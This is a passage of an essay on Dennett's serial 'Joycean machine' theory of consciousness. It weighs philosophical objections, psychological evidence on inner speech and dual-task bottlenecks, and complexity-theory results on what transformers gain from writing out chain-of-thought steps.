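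Churchland's objection about consciousness is stronger. Dennett had asked why a brain that behaves like a von Neumann computer should be conscious when the computer isn't. He answered, on pages 225–26 of *Consciousness Explained*, that a Joycean machine can perceive its own workings with much the same equipment it uses to perceive the world, while an ordinary computer was built with efficient internal links and never needed to look at itself. Churchland objects that this only moves the problem. If we don't understand how seeing a kettle is conscious when a video camera's recording of it is not, we won't understand it any better when the brain is perceiving itself. The brain also tracks the body's hormones, temperature and metabolism all the time, yet people are hardly ever conscious of it.

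Dennett could say that those internal readings are unconscious because they have so little influence on the rest of the brain. That seems a reasonable answer. But then influence explains consciousness, and a brain could have plenty of it without talking to itself.

### Animals and infants

The most concrete disagreement is about how old consciousness is. Churchland thinks it has existed for at least fifty million years, and he takes Dennett to believe that it began some tens of thousands of years ago. Dennett is less definite in *Get Real*, where he says that human cultures of all sorts have had what consciousness requires for tens if not hundreds of thousands of years. In his view, no other species has it in the full sense, and a newborn child doesn't have it yet.

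Dennett says the question of whether babies feel anything has no clear answer, though his view can sound like a claim that they feel nothing. He asks whether it is obvious that there is something it is like to be a python, or a fetus a month before birth. He argues that the less a creature's brain does of what an adult human brain does, the less sure we can be that "what it is like" means anything when we apply it to that creature. He therefore does not accept Block's view that experience stays much the same in every case while access varies.

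Block said that people in any culture that meets their basic needs will have experiences much like ours. Dennett answers by imagining human beings with no culture, each of whom grows up entirely alone, with nobody to feed or cuddle them and no language to learn. He doesn't find it obvious that seeing and hearing would be much the same for them as for us.

He may be right about that, but the child in his example lacks care as well as memes. A child nobody ever held would be damaged in ways that have little to do with memes. A fairer test is a child who has care and company but hardly any language, which is roughly Keller's situation before she was seven. It is hard to believe that she felt nothing when she burned her hand. Dennett can accept that the burn hurt as long as he treats consciousness as a matter of degree, and he says he gave up an early distinction between two sharp levels of awareness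 for something closer to a continuum.

If consciousness is a continuum, dogs and babies are on it too. The Joycean machine would then make human consciousness different from theirs, and a brain could have some consciousness without it. Churchland could accept much of this. He thinks culture has transformed what people are conscious of, through science, art and politics, but didn't make them conscious in the first place. Dennett thinks culture supplies new contents and also changes which parts of the brain can use a given content.

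In *Two Steps Closer on Consciousness*, published in a 2005 book about Churchland's work, Dennett wrote that he and Churchland were interested in the same phenomena and theories, and differed only over where progress was most likely. That is true of much of their dispute, but their disagreement about when consciousness began was over fact as well as strategy.

### Experience without a program

Many philosophers responded to Dennett's attack on Cartesian materialism by saying that nobody believed in it. Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie instead defended it in *A Defence of Cartesian Materialism* (1999), where they describe it as the view that conscious experience is a process of presentation carried out in the brain's physical materials. In their version, this process doesn't have to happen in a single place in the brain.

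O'Brien and Opie start from how a network of brain cells holds information. The strengths of its connections store everything it has learned, such as the appearance of a thousand faces. Its activity at a given moment represents one of these, perhaps the face the person is looking at. O'Brien and Opie call a representation explicit only if it is a stable pattern of activity, and they propose that experience consists of the brain's explicit representations. Many networks have stable patterns at the same time, so a person's experience at any moment combines many elements. A woman at breakfast sees her cup, feels its warmth, hears the radio and wonders whether she is late. If O'Brien and Opie are right, no serial program has to select one of these and make it conscious, because each is conscious already.

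Dennett argues that a content becomes conscious through its effects, whereas O'Brien and Opie argue that it is conscious because of the form in which the brain holds it. On their view, it would be conscious even if it disappeared a moment later without affecting anything.

In *Get Real*, Dennett had argued against similar views held by the philosophers Fred Dretske and David Rosenthal, who also wanted to allow for experiences so brief that the person never notices them. Dennett answered that brief effects are easy to find. Light from an object momentarily changes the retina, and then the first visual area of the cortex. One could call either change conscious, but he saw no good reason to pick one of them.

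O'Brien and Opie use stability to pick out which patterns are experiences, but they still have to explain why a stable pattern should be an experience when an unstable one is not. They also have to answer Churchland's examples. If the patterns that represent a person's temperature and hormones are stable, she has many experiences that she never knows about. If they are not, somebody has to show that they are unstable while the patterns that represent her cup are stable.

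*Get Real* also replies to Dretske, who had insisted that the rich detail of a scene is in our experience because it goes away when we close our eyes. Dennett thinks the detail is mostly out in the world, where we can look at it when we need it. The eye sees sharply only near the centre of its gaze, and the brain doesn't keep a record of the whole scene to compare with the next moment. In experiments by Grimes and by Rensink and colleagues, people failed to notice large changes in what they were looking at. Patients with Anton's syndrome are completely blind and don't realise it. So feeling that we have everything in view at once isn't good evidence that we do.

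These findings show that people overestimate how much they take in, but not that they take in only one thing at a time. Somebody who fails to notice that a house in a picture has changed colour may still have seen the house and the sky together. They may also have missed the change because they forgot the earlier colour, and Dretske could say that they experienced both colours. Dennett would reply, as he did to believers in the Theater, that no evidence could distinguish such an experience from no experience at all. He can maintain that deliberate thought is a serial stream without winning this argument, but he needs to win it to claim that this stream is all there is to human consciousness.

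### Are virtual machines real?

The philosophers Aaron Sloman and Ron Chrisley view virtual machines more favorably than Churchland does, and think Dennett doesn't take them seriously enough. In *Virtual Machines in Philosophy, Engineering & Biology*, Sloman complains that Dennett often mentions virtual machines but regards them as merely a useful fiction. He argues that virtual machines are real because events in them can cause other events, which events in a fiction can't do. For example, if somebody changes a price in a spreadsheet, the total changes too, and a customer may get a larger bill. Sloman and Chrisley hold that a mind contains many virtual machines, running at the same time and affecting one another.

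An example in *Get Real* shows why someone might call virtual things fictions even though they have real effects. The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote a typesetting program in which stretchy "glue" joins each word to the next. The program stretches each line to reach both margins, and the glue determines the width of each gap. There is no glue in the computer, but the gaps on the page are real, and their widths depend on how the glue stretched. Dennett used the example to make a different point, that a virtual thing has only the properties somebody has given it. Knuth made his glue stretch, but he didn't have to make it shiny or give it a smell.

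Dennett's account requires virtual machines to have effects, whatever he calls them, because otherwise talking to oneself would be useless. In *Two Steps Closer on Consciousness*, he describes his position on everyday talk about beliefs and desires as a mild realism, in which such talk picks out real patterns. He could take the same view of the Joycean machine, which would largely resolve the dispute over whether it is a fiction.

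The number of machines matters more for the claim that consciousness is serial. Dennett's later list included one for flying a plane and one for speaking French. A pilot can land a plane while chatting in French to the person beside her. If she is conscious of both, her conscious mind is doing two learned things at once, and at most, each activity is serial on its own. If she lands the plane unconsciously, then running a virtual machine installed by culture is not enough for consciousness. Dennett would probably answer that the conscious activity is whichever has more influence at that moment, and that sometimes there is no fact about which it is. That would again make influence, rather than the serial program, the mark of consciousness.

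### Which claims the objections hit

Block objects to the combination of two claims, that culture installs the machine and that running it is consciousness. Together they imply that consciousness is cultural, which Block rejects. Dennett could avoid this conclusion by giving up either claim.

Churchland's objection also challenges both claims. It weakens the claim about language as well, because a recurrent network can produce sequences without words, though this doesn't show that people's own sequences are wordless. O'Brien and Opie's objection challenges the consciousness claim, but it challenges seriality only if Dennett meant that everything in experience comes one item at a time. Sloman and Chrisley's view bears on seriality in a similar way, because it allows a serial inner monologue as one process among many. None of these critics rejects the claim that the brain works in parallel,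 and the objections from Churchland and from O'Brien and Opie rely on it.

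## Do people think in a single stream of words?

Psychologists can test three of Dennett's claims without settling what consciousness is. If words drive conscious thought, people should find words when they examine their thoughts. If the stream is serial, making two decisions at once should cause interference between them. If culture installs the machine, children should learn from other people how to talk to themselves. The evidence is fairly good for seriality, mixed for culture, and rather bad for the claim about words, at least in its 1991 form.

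### What people find when a beeper sounds

Asking people how they usually think is a poor test, because they have to generalise from memory and may repeat what they believe about minds. Russell Hurlburt, a psychologist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, developed descriptive experience sampling to avoid these problems. A participant carries a beeper that sounds at random, and she notes what was in her mind just before each beep. An interviewer then goes through the notes with her. Over several days she gets better at separating what she experienced from what she assumes she experienced.

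Heavey and Hurlburt (2008), in *The phenomena of inner experience*, used the method with 30 students and found inner speech in about 26% of the samples. Some students had none, while others had it in up to about three-quarters of their samples. Hurlburt, Heavey and Kelsey (2013), in *Toward a phenomenology of inner speaking*, also describe large differences between people. They say inner speaking is most often in the person's own natural voice, but without the sound.

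In about 22% of the samples, students reported what Hurlburt calls unsymbolized thinking, a definite thought that comes without words, images or any other symbols. Hurlburt and Akhter (2008) give the example of Abigail, who wonders whether her friend Julio will pick her up in his car or his pickup truck. She isn't saying this to herself or picturing either vehicle.

In a reply to a critic, *Unsymbolized thinking is a clearly defined phenomenon*, Hurlburt and Akhter (2008) insist that Abigail was wondering specifically which of his two vehicles Julio would drive, rather than having a vague thought about his truck that she turned into a question when the interviewer asked. Hurlburt (2009) adds that some participants, when questioned, withdrew a claim to have been experiencing an attitude and decided it had only been in the background, but they did not withdraw their reports of unsymbolized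 thoughts.

This doesn't make the reports accurate, and people answer very differently depending on how they are asked. Hurlburt (2018) compares two studies of reading. In one, about 59% of participants said yes when asked whether they had experienced inner speech in the split second before a beep. In the other, trained participants read stories by Fitzgerald and Hemingway and described their experience in their own terms, and they almost never reported saying the text to themselves. The two questions were not quite the same, since a reader could be talking to herself about something else, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

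Even by the higher figure, many moments contain no words. That is a problem for anyone who thinks the conscious stream is made of words, but less so for someone who thinks words *drive* it. Abigail may have said "three o'clock, Julio" to herself ten seconds before the beep, and this may have set off the wordless question. A random sample of moments cannot show what caused them. It also does not show that the stream is strictly serial, because a single moment often contains two or three things at once, such as an image and a feeling.

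### People who report little inner speech

If words are important to thinking, people who think in words less should do worse on some tasks. To test this, Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) drew on 1,037 people who had filled in a questionnaire about how they think. They recruited 47 with high scores for inner speech and 46 with low scores, and gave both groups four tasks.

In the first, participants saw five words one after another and typed them in order. In the second, they saw two pictures, such as a sock and a clock, and judged whether the names rhymed. In the third, they alternately added 3 to a number and subtracted 3 from the next, sometimes with a sign or colour to remind them which to do. Earlier studies suggested that people keep track of which operation comes next by talking to themselves.

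| Task | More inner speech | Less inner speech | Did inner speech predict the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words recalled in the right place, out of 5 (dissimilar words) | 4.19 | 3.69 | Yes |
| Correct on rhymes with similar spelling | 92% | 84% | Yes |
| Correct on rhymes with different spelling | 84% | 78% | Yes |
| Correct when switching sums without a reminder | 95% | 93% | No |

The fourth task tested whether silent labels affect what people see. Participants took longer to say that two silhouettes were different when they showed two different dogs (923 milliseconds) than when they showed a dog and a cat (843 milliseconds), perhaps because the word "dog" fitted both. But the delay was the same whether or not participants reported much inner speech.

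The deficits appeared in tasks that depended on the sounds of words, but not where words were just one possible way of keeping track. Participants with little inner speech who said the words aloud did about as well as the other participants on the first two tasks. This fits Dennett's suggestion that silent speech does the job of speech aloud. On the switching task, people seem to have found other methods. Nedergaard mentions in the University of Copenhagen (2024) announcement that some participants tapped with the index finger for one kind of sum and the middle finger for the other.

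Nedergaard and Lupyan proposed the name *anendophasia* for a lack of inner speech, and this caused more dispute than the results did. Lind (2025), in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, called the experiments an original contribution but found no compelling evidence that anyone lacks inner speech entirely. The objection is a fair one. Many participants in the low group reported having some, as Nedergaard and Lupyan acknowledge. (Lind also describes this group as slower at judging rhymes. Their average times were longer, but the statistical analysis found no reliable link between inner speech and speed.)

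Hurlburt (2026), in *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example*, objects to how both sides use his method, descriptive experience sampling. He says the method aims at fidelity, and that anendophasia is an experience, not a construct. A construct such as intelligence is justified by predicting things like exam results. But a woman's score on a rhyming test doesn't establish whether she was talking to herself at 3.15. Fernyhough (2026), in *Inner Speech*, thinks some people probably have no inner speech, but that current methods are not good enough to identify them.

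The study was not preregistered. Its sample was large enough to reliably detect only medium or large effects, so the study could have missed a small disadvantage in task switching. No independent replication seems to have appeared by October 2026.

### Reasoning after language is lost

A stroke can destroy much of a person's language, a condition called aphasia. In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) argue that even severe aphasia does not destroy reasoning, which suggests that reasoning does not depend on language.

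In 2005, Rosemary Varley and colleagues tested three men with severe aphasia. The men could not reliably tell who did what to whom in a sentence like "the lion killed the man", where word order is the only clue. Yet they could do sums in which order mattered just as much, such as 5 − 10 and 10 − 5, and could work out expressions with brackets. Other patients with severe aphasia have solved problems about causes or about another person's false beliefs. There are also people who speak fluently but have serious difficulty reasoning. Fedorenko and her colleagues take the two patterns together as evidence that language and thought are separate abilities.

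Brain imaging gives a similar result in healthy people. Researchers find a person's language areas by comparing her brain activity when she reads sentences with her brain activity when she reads strings of nonsense words. They then measure how those areas respond while she does other tasks. The areas respond strongly to language in any form, but weakly or not at all when people do arithmetic, solve logic problems or hold locations in memory, which rely mostly on other areas.

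A defender of Dennett could reply that losing the ability to speak aloud is different from losing inner speech. In *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia*, a pilot study, most participants reported frequent inner speech. One said he sometimes saw the words, as if on a teleprompter, instead of hearing them. It is therefore risky to assume that a patient has no inner speech. The reply is weak for Varley's three men, though, because a person who can't understand the grammar of a simple sentence is unlikely to be reasoning in sentences.

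Another reply is that these patients lost their language as adults, so words could have trained the rest of their brains decades earlier. In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner accepts that language is only one part of human intelligence but argues that it helps to develop other parts. On this view, the men with aphasia learned arithmetic partly through words and no longer needed them to do it, a possibility that evidence from adults cannot rule out.

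Some evidence also suggests that words help healthy adults think, in a way close to Dennett's story about the flints. Buckner describes work by Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues on how people find their bearings. In a 1999 experiment, they hid an object in a corner of a rectangular room with one coloured wall, turned the participant round until she was disoriented, and asked her to find it. To do so, she had to combine the shape of the room with the colour of the wall, as in "to the left of the blue wall". Adults did this easily. When they had to repeat a recorded speech at the same time, they often went to the diagonally opposite corner, where the walls have the same shape but the wrong colour. They seemed unable to connect the shape and the colour while repeating the speech, even though their brains had registered both.

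Other findings weaken this example of a virtual wire. Ratliff and Newcombe (2008) found that adults could use the coloured wall while repeating speech if the experimenters explained the task more clearly. Monkeys and fish can also combine the two kinds of information. So words seem to be a useful way of making the connection, but not the only one. The finger-tapping results suggest roughly the same about task switching.

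### Two decisions at once

The best evidence for a serial process comes from experiments that hardly involve words. A participant hears a tone and presses one key if it is high and another if it is low. A moment after the tone, a letter appears, and she presses one of two other keys to identify it. She responds to the tone at about her normal speed but is late responding to the letter, and the delay grows as the gap between the tone and the letter gets shorter. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period and have known about it since the 1930s.

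The usual explanation divides each task into three stages: perceiving the signal, which takes time $A$, choosing a response ($B$) and carrying it out ($C$). The first and last stages of one task can overlap with anything in the other, but the brain makes only one choice at a time. If the second signal comes $t$ milliseconds after the first, the time from that signal to its response is

$$RT_2=\max(A_1+B_1,\;t+A_2)+B_2+C_2-t$$

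The participant can start choosing her response to the letter only after she has perceived it and finished choosing her response to the tone. Suppose that in both tasks perceiving takes 100 milliseconds, choosing 150 and responding 100, so that either task takes 350 on its own. If the letter comes 50 milliseconds after the tone, she finishes the choice about the tone 200 milliseconds after the letter. Choosing and making her response to the letter take another 250, so the total is 450 instead of 350. If the letter comes at least 150 milliseconds after the tone, there is no delay.

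The formula also predicts what should happen if the letter is dimmed so that perceiving it takes 50 milliseconds longer. The response should come 50 milliseconds later when the gap is long, but no later when the gap is short, because the participant would have spent that time waiting anyway. Pashler and Johnston tested this in 1989 and found that dimming the letter delayed responses much less when the gap was short. This is good evidence that people can perceive one thing while deciding about another, but can only make one of these decisions at a time.

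It is less clear whether the brain is built this way. Schumacher and colleagues (2001), in *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance*, had people practise two tasks together and gave neither priority. After a few sessions, some participants did both with almost no delay. They may have learned to make two choices at once, or practice may have made the choices so quick that they rarely overlapped.

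Dennett said that the seriality of the stream is not wired in, so it matters to him whether practice can remove the queue. If it can, he was right on this point, but then people are serial only when they haven't had enough practice. If it can't, the brain has a built-in bottleneck that culture did not have to install. Culture would still have a large role, because the bottleneck would limit people to one step at a time without determining which step comes next.

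In *The human Turing machine* (2011), Ariel Zylberberg, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues propose how a parallel brain could run such a sequence. They describe a cycle in which a vast amount of parallel processing leads to a single slow choice. Suppose a participant has to add 2 to a number and say whether the result is more than 5. The participant sees a 4, and many circuits register it simultaneously. Groups of neurons that stand for possible next steps gather evidence from what these circuits have registered. The group for "add 2" reaches its threshold first and suppresses the other groups. It triggers the addition, which puts a 6 in working memory. The evidence now favours "compare with 5", so the group for that step reaches its threshold next.

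*The brain's router* (2010), an earlier paper by the same group, simulated a network of spiking neurons in which a central set of neurons connected sensory input to the right response. Given two tasks in quick succession, the network perceived both signals in parallel, held the second in a memory buffer, and chose the responses one after the other. Its delays resembled those of human participants. The paper puts the time for each step at 100 to 500 milliseconds.

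This closely resembles Dennett's competition among specialists. It keeps the serial, von Neumann part of his machine, but the Joycean part is optional because nothing in the cycle has to be a word. The 6 in working memory could be the sound "six", a picture of six dots, or neither.

The computer scientists Blum and Blum (2021), in *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness*, describe a similar design. Their imaginary machine has a very large number of unconscious processors. At each tick of a clock, every processor submits a small packet of information with a number for its importance. The packets compete in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and the winner goes out to all the processors. The machine is conscious, in Blum and Blum's sense, of one packet at a time. Its inner language, which they call Brainish, includes images, sensations and unsymbolized thoughts. The model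 is a definition and not evidence about people, but it is a precise theory of a strictly serial stream that doesn't have to consist of words.

### Children who talk to themselves aloud

Small children often talk to themselves while they play or struggle with a puzzle. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget called this egocentric speech. He thought it showed that a young child has not yet learned to take a listener into account, and that it disappears as she gets better at conversation. His Russian contemporary Lev Vygotsky thought it becomes silent rather than disappearing. In Fernyhough's summary of his account, the child first works through a task by talking with someone, then talks herself through it aloud, and finally does so silently. Psychologists now call the middle stage private speech.

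Buckner illustrates this with learning to tie shoes. A child has to make several awkward movements in order while keeping the result in mind, and in many cultures adults teach a rhyme about rabbit ears or an animal going under a log. At first the adult says the rhyme. Later the child recites it herself, then mutters it, and finally ties the shoe with no outward sign of the words.

Vygotsky tried to decide between the two theories by experiment. In *Thinking and Speech* (1934), he described placing children among others who could not understand them, because they were deaf or spoke a different language. If egocentric speech came from ignoring the listener, this should have made little difference, but the children talked to themselves much less. Vygotsky concluded that they did not yet distinguish clearly between speaking to others and speaking to themselves. When he made a task harder, for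 example by leaving out a pencil the child needed, egocentric speech nearly doubled. He published few details of these experiments, so it is hard to judge how strong the evidence is.

Later work has mostly supported him. According to Buckner, talking to oneself peaks earlier in children who score higher on intelligence tests and increases when a task is more demanding. Piaget's view makes both results surprising, since clever children should be the first to outgrow an immature habit, and a harder task should not make children more likely to forget their listener.

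This is more encouraging for Dennett than anything in the beeper studies. Vygotsky's child does gradually what Dennett's woman with the flints did by accident, and researchers can observe real children. Fernyhough also notes that inner speech often keeps the to-and-fro of conversation, as we would expect if it began that way. The habit also changes as it becomes internal. Many people's inner speech is highly abbreviated, and sometimes it has hardly any sound.

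But the evidence only partly supports the claim about culture. Culture clearly provides the words and many of the routines, such as the shoelace rhyme, but these studies don't show that children have to learn the habit of using them on themselves. Testing that would require comparing children with vocabularies of the same size whose parents differ in how much they talk them through tasks, ideally with that amount assigned at random.

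### The argument from variation

People who report no inner voice seem to offer a quick refutation of Dennett:

1. Some people have no inner speech.
2. They are conscious and reason well.
3. If running a Joycean machine is what human consciousness is, these people are running one.
4. So words do not drive the machine, at least in their case.

Lind and Fernyhough have shown that the first premise is still unproven. The second is plausible. The people with little inner speech in Nedergaard and Lupyan's study had about as much education as the others, and two of them had a doctorate or a degree in law or medicine. But the experiments required only very short reasoning, and nobody has compared the two groups on a long proof or a complicated plan. The third premise is Dennett's own, and his critics would reject it. Block or Churchland would take a conscious person with no inner voice as evidence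 against Dennett's account of consciousness, and would leave open whether words drive the stream in everyone else.

The argument works even if everyone has some inner speech. Abigail may talk to herself all morning, but if she was conscious when she wondered about Julio's truck, and no words were guiding her, then words do not always drive conscious thought. Most people could probably recall similar moments.

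A defender might answer that she had the words but didn't notice them. *The Nature of Unsymbolized Thinking*, by Vicente and Martínez-Manrique, analyses reports like hers, and Nedergaard and Lupyan credit the pair with the idea that unsymbolized thinking could use the same processes as inner speech, without the felt sound. The low scores for rhymes do not refute this, since soundless words wouldn't help anyone judge a rhyme. But the answer is awkward for Dennett, because the woman in his story gets her answer by *hearing* her own question. A sentence not heard even inwardly would have to reach the rest of the brain by some internal route, and his story starts with no such route.

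Dennett could also say that people are unreliable at describing their own thinking, which he already believed. The reading studies give him some support. But if self-reports are too unreliable to show that Abigail's thought was wordless, they can't show that anyone's stream is made of words either. Nedergaard and Lupyan found that people with more inner speech guessed that it was more common in others, so a philosopher who has a lot of it may easily assume that everyone does.

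It would be better not to insist on words. Deaf people can sign to themselves, which is language but not speech, and abacus users move imaginary beads. The people who tapped their fingers to keep track of their sums were stimulating themselves, much as Dennett describes, with a code they had made up. But images can't replace words in every case. Aristotle and Hume held that all conscious thought needs images of some kind, including the imagined sounds of words. In *Aphantasia, Unsymbolized Thinking and Conscious Thought*, Krempel (2023) argues that unsymbolized thinking casts doubt on this view, as do people who cannot form mental images in any of the senses.

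The best defense of the Joycean machine is probably that words train it but needn't be present whenever it runs. A girl who learned to plan by answering her father's questions might, at thirty, plan a journey with few words or none. This view would fit the aphasia cases, the beeper studies and Vygotsky's observations of children. The mature machine would then be serial and learned but only sometimes verbal, and even an accurate transcript of a person's inner speech would leave out much of her thinking.

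## What writing out steps lets a transformer compute

A person may be able to plan a journey without putting any of the steps into words. The recurrent wiring that Churchland describes, which an ordinary transformer lacks, lets a brain feed its own results back into itself. The transformer can also work without words, but only for a limited number of steps in a row, because its results return from the top layer to the bottom only as the tokens it writes.

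### Five cups and a ball

Five cups stand in a row at positions 1 to 5, with a ball under the cup at position 2. Someone swaps the cups at positions 2 and 4, and then makes five more swaps. Where is the ball at the end? A model that writes out its steps could answer like this:

| Positions swapped | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | The ball is at 4 |
| 1 and 3 | The ball is at 4 |
| 4 and 5 | The ball is at 5 |
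| 1 and 5 | The ball is at 1 |
| 2 and 4 | The ball is at 1 |
| 1 and 3 | The ball is at 3 |

To write the last number, a forward pass needs only the sixth swap from the question and the 1 from the line above, which gives the ball's position after the first five swaps. Attention can fetch both, and since the sixth swap exchanges positions 1 and 3, the ball moves to 3. With 600 swaps, the last line would take hardly more work than the first.

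If the model has to answer at once, it must get from the list of swaps to the 3 in a single pass. The obvious method is to follow the ball from one swap to the next, which takes 600 steps in a row for 600 swaps, but even large models have only around a hundred layers.

Parallel hardware allows a faster method, because the combined effect of two swaps doesn't depend on where the ball is. For example, swapping positions 2 and 4 and then 4 and 5 moves the contents of 2 to 5, of 4 to 2, and of 5 to 4. A network could combine consecutive swaps in pairs, all at the same time, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. That takes ten rounds for 600 swaps and twenty for a million. The network has to track all five positions instead of just the ball's, but in principle it could handle a very long list in a single pass.

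So the number of layers limits how many operations in a row can depend on one another, which isn't the same as the number of swaps. The number of rounds still grows with the list, so a long enough list would need more rounds than any fixed number of layers could carry out, unless there is an even better shortcut.

### The limit on a single pass

Complexity theorists study this kind of question with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each turn some bits into one bit. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. The class $\mathsf{TC}^0$ contains the problems that circuits can solve without getting deeper as the input gets longer. These circuits may use AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, where a majority gate outputs 1 if at least half of its inputs are 1. The number of gates may grow only as fast as some fixed power of the input's length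 $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. Without this limit, a shallow circuit could contain a table with the answer for every possible input.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that a transformer that answers in one forward pass can solve only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$. This is roughly because each layer consists of operations, such as addition and multiplication, that fixed-depth circuits can carry out, and the number of layers is also fixed. The limit applies whatever the weights are, so training cannot remove it. $\mathsf{TC}^0$ still includes many problems, such as multiplying and dividing long numbers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, puts essentially all known results about transformers without a chain of thought inside $\mathsf{TC}^0$.

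The proof allows the number of bits in each activation to grow with the logarithm of the text's length. It also assumes that the network adds up a long list exactly and rounds at the end, whereas real chips round after every addition. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) took this repeated rounding into account in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They found that if every number has a fixed number of bits, a single pass can do even less. On long inputs, it can't tell whether a string contains an even or an odd number of 1s. They left open the case where precision grows with the text's length and the numbers have exponents, as floating-point numbers do. Nobody has shown that the $\mathsf{TC}^0$ limit holds in that case with repeated rounding.

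Nobody has proved that the cups problem lies outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$ either. In 1986 David Barrington proved that combining reorderings of five objects is as hard as any problem in a class called $\mathsf{NC}^1$. This class contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length, as the rounds of pairing do. If circuits of fixed depth could follow the cups through any number of swaps, they could solve everything in $\mathsf{NC}^1$. Most complexity theorists believe that they can't. (Five is the smallest number of cups for which this works. For four, there is a method of fixed depth.)

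### How much the written steps add

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's abilities grow with the number of tokens it may write before answering. They compared it with a Turing machine, Turing's imaginary pencil-and-paper computer. Their main result includes these bounds:

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))\;\subseteq\;\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))\;\subseteq\;\widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2+n^2)$$

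Here $n$ is the length of the input, and $\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))$ contains the problems that a Turing machine can solve in about $t(n)$ steps. $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ contains the problems that some transformer can solve after writing $t(n)$ tokens. The tilde means the formula ignores logarithmic factors. The left half implies that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine by writing one token for each of the machine's steps.

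A transformer can only add to the end of its text, so it can't erase symbols as a Turing machine does on its tape. To simulate the machine, Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer instead records the symbol the machine writes at each step and the direction it moves. The transformer adds up the moves to find where the machine is on the tape, then uses attention to retrieve the last symbol the machine wrote there.

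The gain depends heavily on how much the model writes:

| Tokens written | For an input of length 1,000 | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | About 10 | At most the problems that need very little memory (the class $\mathsf{L}$) |
| Proportional to $n$ | About 1,000 | Everything a finite automaton can do, and possibly more |
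| Any fixed power of $n$ | 1,000,000 for $n^2$ | Exactly the problems in $\mathsf{P}$ |

A finite automaton is a machine that has a fixed number of states and reads one symbol at a time. The cups fit this description, with a state for each of the five places the ball could be and a symbol for each swap, so a chain as long as the list is enough. $\mathsf{P}$ is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as some fixed power of the input's length. The last row follows from the formula because the square of a fixed power is also a fixed power, which makes the upper and lower bounds both $\mathsf{P}$.

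Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify a concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of tokens would help. Li and colleagues' proof suggests why. If each token is a yes or a no, ten tokens can form only 1,024 chains, so parallel hardware can replace the chain by checking every possibility at once. A thousand tokens can form $2^{1000}$ chains, too many for any circuit of a reasonable size to check.

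These results also require some idealised components. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer divides its attention equally among the best-matching positions, gives none to the rest, and needs a slightly unusual form of normalisation.

### One gate at a time

Li and colleagues proved a related result by imitating circuits instead of Turing machines. A transformer can produce the output of a circuit with $T$ gates by writing $T$ tokens, each the value of one gate. Suppose a circuit takes two bits, $a$ and $b$, and outputs 1 only when $a=0$ and $b=1$. Given those inputs, the model first writes 1 for "not $a$". In the next pass, attention retrieves this 1 and the value of $b$, and the model writes 1 because both are 1. The vector that marks each position also specifies which gate comes next and where to find its inputs.

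Even if a circuit were a million gates deep, each pass would have to compute only one gate. Once the model has written a value, later passes take it as input at the first layer and can use every layer to process it. A row of dots wouldn't help in this way because it contains no values. Li and colleagues use this to explain why dots did not improve the answers in Wei and colleagues' experiment.

Their result shows less than Merrill and Sabharwal's about what a single program can do, because the circuit may be different for every input length and the position vectors have to contain all of these circuits. But it works with numbers of fixed precision, where the benefit of writing doesn't depend on any conjecture. A single pass provably cannot tell whether a long string of bits has an odd or even number of 1s, while a model that writes down "odd" or "even" after each bit can. When precision grows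 with the text, the proof that writing helps depends on the unproven assumption that $\mathsf{TC}^0$ is smaller than $\mathsf{NC}^1$, or than some larger class such as $\mathsf{P}$.

Li and colleagues then trained small transformers on several tasks. In the one closest to the cups, the model read a series of reorderings of five objects and had to combine them. Without written steps, its accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing at random among five options. With the partial results written out, even shallow models learned the task. The same happened with repeatedly squaring a number and keeping the remainder, and with evaluating circuits. Adding numbers and keeping the remainder lies in $\mathsf{TC}^0$, and shallow models could do it without written steps if the input was not too long. They still did much better with written steps, especially on long inputs.

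Li and colleagues tested whether the chains helped only by giving the models more to learn from. They trained other models to predict the same partial results without letting them read those results back. On the tasks that were hard to parallelise, these models did worse than those with a chain of thought, especially when they had few layers. This is fairly direct evidence that the chain-of-thought models benefited from reusing their written results.

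But the experiments don't show that a model would come up with such chains by itself. Li and colleagues designed the chains by hand. To save computing time, they also tested the models by giving them correct chains and checking whether they predicted every next token, rather than having them write whole chains alone. The theorems are even further from ordinary training, since they prove that suitable weights exist but give no reason to expect training to find them.

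### Problems with no known shortcut

Li and colleagues call the cups problem inherently serial, although swaps can be combined in pairs as a shortcut. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more strictly. It defines a problem as parallel if circuits of reasonable size can solve it with a depth that grows only as some power of the logarithm of the input's length, and as inherently serial if it needs more depth than that. The cups problem is parallel by this definition.

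One of their examples is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off. Eight rules determine a cell's next state from its present state and those of its two neighbours. The next row is easy to work out, but nobody knows how to predict a cell many rows ahead without computing nearly everything in between. Rule 110 can imitate any computer program, so a general shortcut for it would be a shortcut for every problem in $\mathsf{P}$. Computer scientists widely believe that no such shortcut exists, but this too is unproved.

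Liu and colleagues suggest that mathematical questions, planning and predicting how objects collide are also inherently serial, so parallel hardware alone will not be enough for them. They add that this applies to the hardest cases. A parallel method may solve most of the cases that come up in practice, or give a good enough approximation. For example, a solver can fill in many squares of an easy Sudoku independently, but in a hard one each square depends on the others. If a model answers a question correctly without writing out any steps, the question may have been an easy one.

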